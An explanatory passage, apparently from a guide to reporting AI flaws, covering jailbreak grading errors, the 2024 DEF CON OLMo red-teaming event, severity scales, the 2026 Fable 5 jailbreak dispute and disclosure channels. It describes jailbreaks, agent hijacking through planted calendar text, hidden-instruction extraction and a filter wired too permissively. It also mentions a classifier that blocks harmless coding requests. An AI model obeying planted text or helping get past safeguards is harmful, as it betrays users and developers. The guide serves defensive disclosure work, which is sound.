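Language models are much cheaper graders, but they often mistake a useless answer for a harmful one. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested one that was instructed to treat answers as harmless if they agreed to help but then provided nothing. It still gave such answers an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1. Another model grader overrated the harm of irrelevant answers and answers that only repeated the question, but underrated the harm of some that began with a refusal and then complied.

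These errors can swamp a low success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation as:

expected measured rate = (true positive rate × true success rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true success rate))

Suppose a jailbreak works 5% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 10% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 0.045 + 0.095, or 14%, and about two-thirds of the reported successes will be false. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate: (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

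Grader errors also vary with the model being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automated graders often misclassified a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. In their own worked example, a grader is 80% accurate on each of two systems that both fail half the time, yet the measured failure rates are 60% for one and 46% for the other.

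The International Network advises evaluators to check a model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. A tester with a few dozen trials can read them all instead.

### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

In August 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit, let visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference look for flaws in its OLMo language model. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the organisers' side. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the organisers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

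AI2 published documentation that deliberately claimed more than the model could do, and participants had to show that a claim was false. The panel, from AI2 and its partner UL Research Institutes, assessed whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the documentation. The software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't submit only the attempts that worked. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

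The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The most common reason for rejection was that the participant had found a new example of a known failure without showing that the model failed systematically.

One security engineer kept submitting single prompts that got past the safeguards, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel added a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept the $500 bounty for systematic failures. Many single-prompt jailbreaks followed, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for them, which frustrated the engineer again. After several conversations with the panel, he produced the broader evidence it wanted and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, bringing his total to $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments,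 and they recommend keeping small awards but limiting them.

There could also have been a dispute over what had failed. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model meant to filter harmful requests and answers. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected the two more permissively than intended. When WildGuard flagged something, the system instructed OLMo to refuse but didn't guarantee a refusal. Participants couldn't see this, and some of their jailbreaks resulted from the connection rather than a weakness in either model. Outside testers usually can't see how a product's parts are connected either, so they should describe what the whole product did instead of guessing which part failed.

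A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation could be read as supporting that use, and AI2 changed it to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues say the change substantially reduces the risk among responsible users, but it probably does little for people who never read the documentation.

The exercise is good evidence that people used to finding single failures can learn to demonstrate systematic ones, but they had a lot of help from staff in the same room who explained what was missing. McGregor and colleagues doubt the event would have worked without that help. They also found automated scoring "more confusing than useful" and say the most valuable addition would be a way for participants to label outputs by hand.

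### Proving a dangerous finding safely

Harmless stand-ins work well for demonstrating data leaks and agent hijacking. To show that an assistant leaks other people's emails, a tester can open a second account, put an invented password in its inbox and try to extract the password from the first account. To show that an agent can be hijacked, the tester can plant text that asks it to create a calendar entry called "test" rather than to send money. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that OpenAI's programme requires researchers to use their own test accounts as the victims. If a test reaches real data anyway, the tester should stop and say so in the report, as Anthropic's policy requires.

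Jailbreaks are harder to demonstrate safely. A tester can choose a mild request that the developer also blocks, limit the length of the output and stop once the model has clearly begun to answer. But these precautions weaken her evidence. An opening line of agreement is the kind of output that model graders mistake for a success, and the developer may protect its most dangerous subjects with extra classifiers that a mild request doesn't trigger. She should claim only what she saw, for instance that the model began to answer 14 of 20 requests it normally refuses, and leave further tests to the developer's specialists.

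Most readers of the report don't need the dangerous passages, so the tester can replace each one with a short description such as "four steps with quantities, removed". She should delete the original text rather than cover it with a black box, because text under a box in a PDF can often still be copied. She should also remove any passwords, access keys and other people's names from the logs.

If the developer needs the originals and the law allows the researcher to hold them, she should encrypt them, limit who has access and agree on a date for deleting them. She can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, to check later whether anyone has altered the file. She should send the originals separately from the summary, through the developer's secure portal or by encrypted email to an address the developer has confirmed. Pasting them into another company's model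 for grading gives that company a copy and may get her account closed.

Longpre and colleagues let people create and download a FLARE-AI report without storing it on a server. They acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. A tester's laptop can become a target too.

### Signs of weak evidence in a report

Selective sampling often shows in a report that gives ten impressive transcripts without the total number of attempts, or whose trial numbers jump from 14 to 31. A report that includes a total can also mislead. If an attack works 40% of the time and a tester runs three batches of 20, there is about a 57% chance that at least one batch reaches 50%. A tester who reports only the best batch will therefore often appear to meet OpenAI's threshold. The full logs or a plan registered in advance would expose this.

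A change in model version usually appears as a sudden break in the results. If an attack works 18 times out of 20 on Monday and twice out of 20 on Tuesday, the combined rate of 50% describes neither day. The developer may have updated the model, or its monitoring may have flagged the account. Alternating attack trials with control trials helps because a change in the model will then affect both. If the transcripts include dates and version names, the developer can check them against its release records, which may explain why its engineers can't reproduce a finding that was real a week earlier.

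A baseline is missing when a report gives a high success rate for the technique but none for the plain request, or compares rates that the tester counted differently. Chouldechova and colleagues found such a comparison in a paper that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method succeeded on a request if any of 392 attempts worked, while the older method was judged on a single output.

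## Judging how serious a finding is

The student can now show that her invitations hijack the calendar assistant, and the developer's staff have to decide how serious that is. Their judgment will largely determine how soon they fix it and how much they pay her. If she calls it a critical vulnerability when all she has shown is a cancelled lunch, they'll probably be more suspicious of her next report.

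Some organisations have put these links in writing. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks. 0DIN, which pays researchers for AI jailbreaks, accepts only submissions that score at least 70% on the tests described in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

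### Why scores for software bugs fit poorly

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw and how badly an attack harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected system. A jailbreak may harm none of these, and it would then score zero under a literal reading of CVSS version 3.1. For example, if a chatbot explains how to write ransomware, the developer's servers keep running and its customers' data stays private, but a hospital may later lose its records.

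Prompt injections fit CVSS better, but their effects depend on what the model can access. The sentence that makes the student's assistant cancel lunch might make another company's assistant pay a fake invoice. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* makes a similar point about jailbreaks, contrasting a customer-service chatbot with a model that can change a company's live systems on its own.

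CVSS has also disappointed many people who use it for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

### Anthropic's draft scale

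In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it wouldn't apply to the student's invitations. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models already give an attacker the same help | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
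| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try, with little skill |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

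Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at prompting language models. If a jailbreak gives professional hackers something new but takes a prompting specialist weeks to repeat, it would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If most of the vulnerabilities a model reports don't exist, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

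The grader adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks, which gets CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials, which gets CJS-0.

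If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it because the model revealed a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, because nobody can fix the weakness soon, or because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another open finding.

The floor constrains developers less than it seems to, because a developer that wants a low rating can give low scores on the axes, and a zero for capability gain is enough on its own. The discoverability axis also gives a technique a lower rating if the tester keeps it secret than if they post it on social media. That is reasonable as a measure of present danger, but a developer that based its bounties directly on CJS levels would pay responsible testers less.

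### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. It became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model so that it finds this flaw in the code.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, even though the model does the same thing. The jailbreak's capability gain is zero, so scoring stops and it gets CJS-0. By contrast, Log4Shell's own CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10.

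A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools the grader compared. The rating may also go out of date quickly. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects some advanced capabilities to become commonplace defensive practice.

The fall to zero makes sense for Log4Shell, because the scanners that find it also help defenders remove it. A fall to zero would be less reassuring for help with writing malware, because wide availability of that help mostly benefits attackers. If jailbreaks got the same malware out of three companies' models, each company could point to the other two and claim that the jailbreak of its own model added nothing. A final version of the scale should treat help from other models as already available only if they give it without a jailbreak.

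### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks by how much they unblock. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to one of those requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour that Anthropic does want to prevent. The company usually rates its severity as low to moderate because the attacker can do little else with it. Universal jailbreaks concern the company most.

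A jailbreak's breadth matters because most serious attacks take several steps. Someone with a universal jailbreak can get help with all of them, while someone with a narrow one has to find another way to do the rest. But a single answer can be enough for a serious attack if it reveals an unknown security flaw in software that millions of people use, which is why Anthropic lets graders raise the severity level of a narrow jailbreak.

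*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a different set of axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" and "diffusion" are close to Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent on the CJS scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a longer conversation or a long task an agent carries out alone. Anthropic should probably add a similar measure, because as agents do more of the work in cyberattacks, a jailbreak that lasts through a long task is much more useful to an attacker than one that gets a single reply.

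### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic said testers had found no universal jailbreak in about 1,000 hours. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single replies within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

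Most of what is known about the next three days comes from unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model.

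Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and that at least five other companies also called officials around the same time. It isn't clear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. An unnamed source in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) claims that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon says it doesn't share details of such discussions.

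Accounts of what happened on 12 June differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and provided no details of the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied that it ever refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

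That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the order at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable 5 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

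Anthropic privately showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused an initial request but then helped to fix the code, and the researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks the export controls were misguided.

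Moussouris is well qualified to judge, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, and she acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the report yet.

**Anthropic's comparison.** Anthropic later confirmed that Fable 5 had identified a number of vulnerabilities for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the exploit could reproduce it, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. On the CJS scale, the capability gain shown in the report would therefore be at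 or near zero.

Government officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that other companies' models weren't a comparable threat because none had reached the level of Mythos. Another source said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had.

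Politics complicates the case because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether national security was the real motive.

In the technical disagreement, Anthropic was judging what the researchers had got out of the model, while the officials seem to have been judging what the researchers might have got out of it. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what they did get, but weak evidence of what they could have. If Haiku 4.5 can do a task, getting Fable 5 to do it doesn't show whether the same technique would also unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on problems that weaker models can't solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the results it published cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.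 A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but didn't give the results.

To fix this, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to the US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, so it made more. Anthropic doesn't mention this in its own account, and says CAISI's researchers agree that both the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap.

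The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying to would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that she was wrong about the reported technique, but Anthropic concedes that the new classifier more often blocks harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

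A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have found a different jailbreak of Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what he said were the model's hidden instructions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a real one would have to get past its core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Schneier (2026) nevertheless wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's cyber restriction had been "bypassed within days". Screenshots aren't enough to settle the disagreement. The hidden instructions add little to the claim, since Anthropic publishes its models' instructions and doesn't count revealing them as a cybersecurity risk.

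### Who should grade a finding

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers mostly grade jailbreaks themselves, against rubrics that researchers can't see. A finding that gets the top rating from one developer "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". Low grades also support developers' safety claims and may save them from paying a bounty. Without the rubric, researchers can't tell whether a low grade reflects a weak finding or a reading of the rubric that favors the developer.

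Anthropic's conduct in June gives the objection some support. It already called the jailbreak narrow on the day of the order, and weeks later it published a scale on which scoring can end at capability gain, its main argument against the government. But the rule is sensible in itself, and CNAS had independently proposed rating already-available capabilities as low severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of self-grading, support the CJS scale and want other developers to help develop it.

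Developers also complain, fairly, that outsiders often present narrow results as broad ones. The panel at the 2024 DEF CON exercise sent most reports back as insignificant, and anyone paid by severity has a reason to overstate it. Anthropic argued in June that if governments recalled every developer's models over findings like Amazon's, this "would essentially halt all new model deployments." But the Amazon case is weaker evidence against outside testers than it may appear, because Jassy reportedly told Bessent that his concern extended to every frontier model. Any exaggeration may have come later.

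Both sides' incentives distort grades, so it makes sense to look for ways to check them.

**Published rubrics** take little effort to apply and let a tester see which score to dispute. 0DIN publishes its whole formula, which bases 40% of the score on how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects, 30% on how well it adapts to other subjects and 30% on how dangerous the outputs are. Unlike the CJS scale, the formula has no separate term for what an attacker could already do. The same jailbreak could therefore rank high with 0DIN and get CJS-0 from Anthropic, with both grades correct under their own rules.

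Resilient Cyber warns that a severity scale run by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and suggests that an independent body run it instead, such as OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of that project, but the argument doesn't depend on that connection.

**Appeals.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to be able to review a disputed grade against the published rubric. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include such cases in published statistics. Anthropic's decision to show Moussouris the Amazon report was somewhat like an informal appeal, but Anthropic chose the reviewer. A proper process would need experts whom neither side had chosen and who could lawfully handle dangerous material. It would cost less than outside grading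 of every report, because most grades wouldn't be disputed.

**Outside graders.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to eventually grade all reports on one scale. CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. Government graders can see classified intelligence about attackers and don't profit from a model's sales. But they have their own interests, and a developer in a political dispute with the administration would have trouble trusting their ratings. An independent clearinghouse would avoid this problem if the developers funding it couldn't choose its graders.

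Published rubrics and appeals look like the best place to start, since developers could adopt both without waiting for a new institution. Meanwhile, testers can rate their own findings on each axis and give the evidence for each score. A tester whose technique worked on one task should call it narrow, even if she suspects it would work on more. If the developer then grades the finding lower, the tester can ask which score it disagrees with.

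## Choosing a reporting channel and writing the report

A developer can act on a finding only if it reaches the right team. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of report, and that many of the AI researchers they spoke to hadn't heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. The student's choice is easier than most, because one company makes both her calendar assistant and the model behind it. She still has to decide whether a cancelled lunch is a security problem, a safety problem or neither.

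### From the finding to the recipient

A report should go to whichever company can stop the problem, and the right inbox there depends on what the finding lets someone do. A tester can go down this list and stop at the first line that fits:

1. Sexual images of children go to a hotline or the police, never to a developer's form.
2. If attackers are already using the weakness, tell the developer's security team the same day. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency CISA also takes reports of security incidents on any company's systems.
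3. If the problem appears in one company's product but not in the underlying model, tell that company (the deployer). A shop whose chatbot recites a discount code can rewrite the chatbot's hidden instructions, but the model's developer can't do that for it.
4. If the tester can get into data, accounts or features that should be closed to her, use the security inbox or the public bug bounty.
5. If planted text can hijack another person's agent, look for a safety bounty that covers agents. If there isn't one, use the security inbox.
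6. If it's a jailbreak, look for an open programme that covers the subject. Otherwise, choose between an invitation-only bounty, which may pay but usually requires an NDA, and the developer's safety inbox.
7. If the model causes harm without an attacker, as with the marzipan recipe, use the safety inbox. If someone has already been hurt, consider a public incident database as well.

For the third line, the tester can try the same request in the developer's own app, if its rules allow that. If she still can't tell which company is responsible, she should report to the one whose name is on the product and ask it to pass the report on.

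The student's finding fits the fifth line. At OpenAI it would go to the safety bounty, although her success rate is probably too low to qualify. Choosing the wrong program there does little harm, because OpenAI may move reports between its safety and security bounties. GitHub, by contrast, closes reports on excluded subjects as "Not Applicable", which can lower the reporter's standing on HackerOne.

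CERT/CC is the fallback if a company has no channel or doesn't answer. It takes vulnerability reports about any company's systems and lets reporters stay anonymous, which only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow. Its form has 13 required fields, compared with four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form and five on Anthropic's. CERT/CC mostly works on software and has only begun to take on AI vulnerabilities, so it is probably a better place to report the student's hijacked assistant than a jailbreak about biology.

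Many companies list their security contact in a file on their website called security.txt. Anthropic's file gives a HackerOne form, a link to its disclosure policy and an expiry date of 31 December 2026. The expiry date is useful because contacts change. Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme on HackerOne and now directs reporters to its public bounty. Its disclosure policy from February 2025 gives an email address beginning "usersafety" for reporting jailbreaks, while its bounty rules from May 2026 give one beginning "modelbugbounty". A tester should use the newer address, and can copy in the older one if the email contains only a summary.

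### What the main developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. They found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. ITPro reports that Microsoft is widening its bug bounty to cover all its products and third-party code. Companies change these rules often, so a tester should read the company's current rules before sending a report.

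| Developer | What its public programmes accept | Where a jailbreak can go |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Software flaws, hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways around account bans | A private biology programme, by application; other private campaigns from time to time |
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | An open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5; a private biology programme; an email address for the rest |
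| Google | Software flaws, with a pause for most of its open-source products; three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside its products |
| Microsoft | Software flaws across its products and in third-party code | Ask first, because wide product coverage doesn't mean that jailbreaks count |
| Meta, which has also released open-weight models | Traditional security flaws, such as access to other users' accounts | Excluded |
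| SpaceXAI | Traditional security flaws | A general safety email address |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers that take jailbreaks, pay for them only through private programmes. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) seeks universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted testers receive the questions and free access to a copy of the company's latest model and classifiers, which they may use only for this work. OpenAI's biology programme also takes applications all year, but in July the company announced that only GPT-5.6 would remain in scope after the 27th. Someone who breaks an older OpenAI model should therefore check whether GPT-5.6 has the same weakness.

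OpenAI's safety bounty also considers some unlisted flaws case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so suggesting a fix can affect whether a report qualifies. Jailbreaks probably won't get an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, because OpenAI (2025) excludes model safety problems from its policy for assigning CVE numbers.

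Anthropic's cyber programme, which it launched on HackerOne after Fable 5 returned to service in July, is the most open of these routes. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The programme covers one model and one subject, which Anthropic defines to exclude fraud without malware and cheating in games.

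Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones, since the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over its cyber capabilities. The timing supports them, but a more innocent explanation is that a software company can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model reveals, while there is no comparable fix for a new pathogen. That would justify keeping the model's dangerous answers secret, though it's a weaker reason to stop a tester from saying, years later, that she found a jailbreak and Anthropic fixed it.

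### Google's reason for excluding jailbreaks

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. OpenAI similarly said in its 2024 Bugcrowd rules that model safety issues were a poor fit for a bounty because they weren't discrete bugs that could be fixed directly, and it sent people to a separate form.

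Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. One is a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". They got no acknowledgement after using it and had no way to track their report. The other is a form for reporting unlawful content, with a notice that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works, so a tester can flag a bad answer but can't explain the technique that could produce many more.

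Google's argument is a better reason not to pay for each jailbreak than not to read reports of them. To run a bounty, a company must be able to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw and whether a fix has worked, and both are harder with a model than with a web form. It can monitor an inbox for reports without doing either. If fixing jailbreaks does take years of research, the researchers will also need examples, preferably with the method included. OpenAI has shown that a company can even pay for a narrow class of jailbreaks if it defines success in advance.

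### Findings that affect several developers

Suppose the student's stray sentence also hijacks two other companies' assistants. Each company can fix only its own assistant, so she should report to all three. Anthropic asks for a separate report to each affected organisation and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' services. She should say which products she tested and list separately any others she suspects are affected. She would need separate permission to test those.

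Sending the reports on the same day makes sense because otherwise the first company might fix the flaw and describe it publicly while the other two are still exposed. Each report should name the other recipients so that they can coordinate, but it doesn't need to include logs from a competitor's product. If the companies can't agree on timing, CERT/CC can mediate.

Deployers also need a warning. The developer has a list of its paying customers, so the tester should ask the developer to warn them. Deployers of open-weight models are harder to reach because people can download the weights without being anyone's customer. The tester can tell the developer and the main sites that host the model, but everyone else will have to learn about the problem from a later public notice.

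Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the NDAs for OpenAI's and Anthropic's private bounties don't clearly allow a tester to report a jailbreak that works on several models to a second developer. Anyone with such a finding should get written permission to report it elsewhere before submitting it, or use a reporting channel without an NDA.

A developer that receives a report could pass it on to other developers. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the public can't see how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so for now a tester can't count on a report to one company reaching the others. Filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to Zhu and colleagues.

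### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an attempt to replace those dozen forms with one. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 reporting systems run by developers, security coordinators and incident databases. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Nine of the systems allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had published the finding or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports were urgent.

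The tool grew out of a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for standard flaw reports and shared infrastructure for sending them to everyone affected. It keeps the proposal's broad idea of a flaw, so a reporter doesn't have to decide whether biased loan advice counts as a "vulnerability" before starting a report. Zhu and colleagues also trace the tool to lessons from the red-teaming at DEF CON.

The form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two determine which later questions appear. A report has between 17 and 30 fields, but only six are required. After the reporter names the affected model, the tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases as recipients, and the reporter chooses among them. The tool then produces a report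 in a standard format that the recipients' software can read.

Zhu and colleagues, who built FLARE-AI, say the demonstration delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as routing submissions directly into CERT/CC's process. For other organisations, it provides a list of recipients and a file to download. A reporter who ticks a developer's name should still send the file herself and wait for an acknowledgement.

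Security researchers tested early versions of the tool by reporting real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to improvements such as an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The six required fields may get more people to report, but they probably won't satisfy a strict triage team, so a tester who has kept good records should fill in the optional fields too.

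### The case for a clearing house

FLARE-AI can pass a report on, but it doesn't check whether the finding is real. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do both. It would accept reports year-round from people whose identities it had verified, and outside specialists would help it grade the reports. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty from money the developers had contributed, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took.

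Their best argument is that a clearing house would help with findings that affect several companies, because a developer has little commercial reason to warn its rivals and a lone tester may not know whom to call. It would also help when a developer ignores a report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. A clearing house couldn't have forced SpaceXAI to fix the problem, but it could have told governments about it and counted the ignored report in its statistics.

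The plan depends on developers agreeing to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect legal liability and regulation to push them to do so. But liability also gives developers a reason to avoid written records of known risks, and a clearing house would create many such records. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether courts and regulators treat an ignored report as worse than a documented one.

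Adding AI specialists to CERT/CC may be easier than founding a new body, and Longpre and colleagues want AI reporting to make more use of CERT/CC. CERT/CC would need people who can judge whether a model's answer about a toxin is correct, and funding for the time spent reading worthless reports.

### What overloaded triage teams reject

According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and the average report is three times as long, because people use AI agents both to find vulnerabilities and to write them up. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the Go programming language. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that Google blamed a rise in automated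 submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027.

A duplicate report can still describe a real flaw, because people who run the same AI tool on the same code may all find the same one. Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can fully reproduce, and pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. A tester with solid evidence therefore risks losing the payment if she delays her report to polish the prose, and she won't earn more by splitting one flaw into several reports.

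Invalid reports do more damage. curl, a free and widely used program for transferring files, had a bug bounty from April 2019 until 31 January 2026, when its founder, Stenberg, closed it for reasons he explains in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The bounty had been useful, turning up about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by his count in The Stack, but false reports took a long time to disprove and wore the maintainers down. Stenberg complained that reporters "try too hard to twist whatever they find into something horribly bad". An earlier rule required reporters to declare any use of AI, but it failed because people soon stopped admitting to it.

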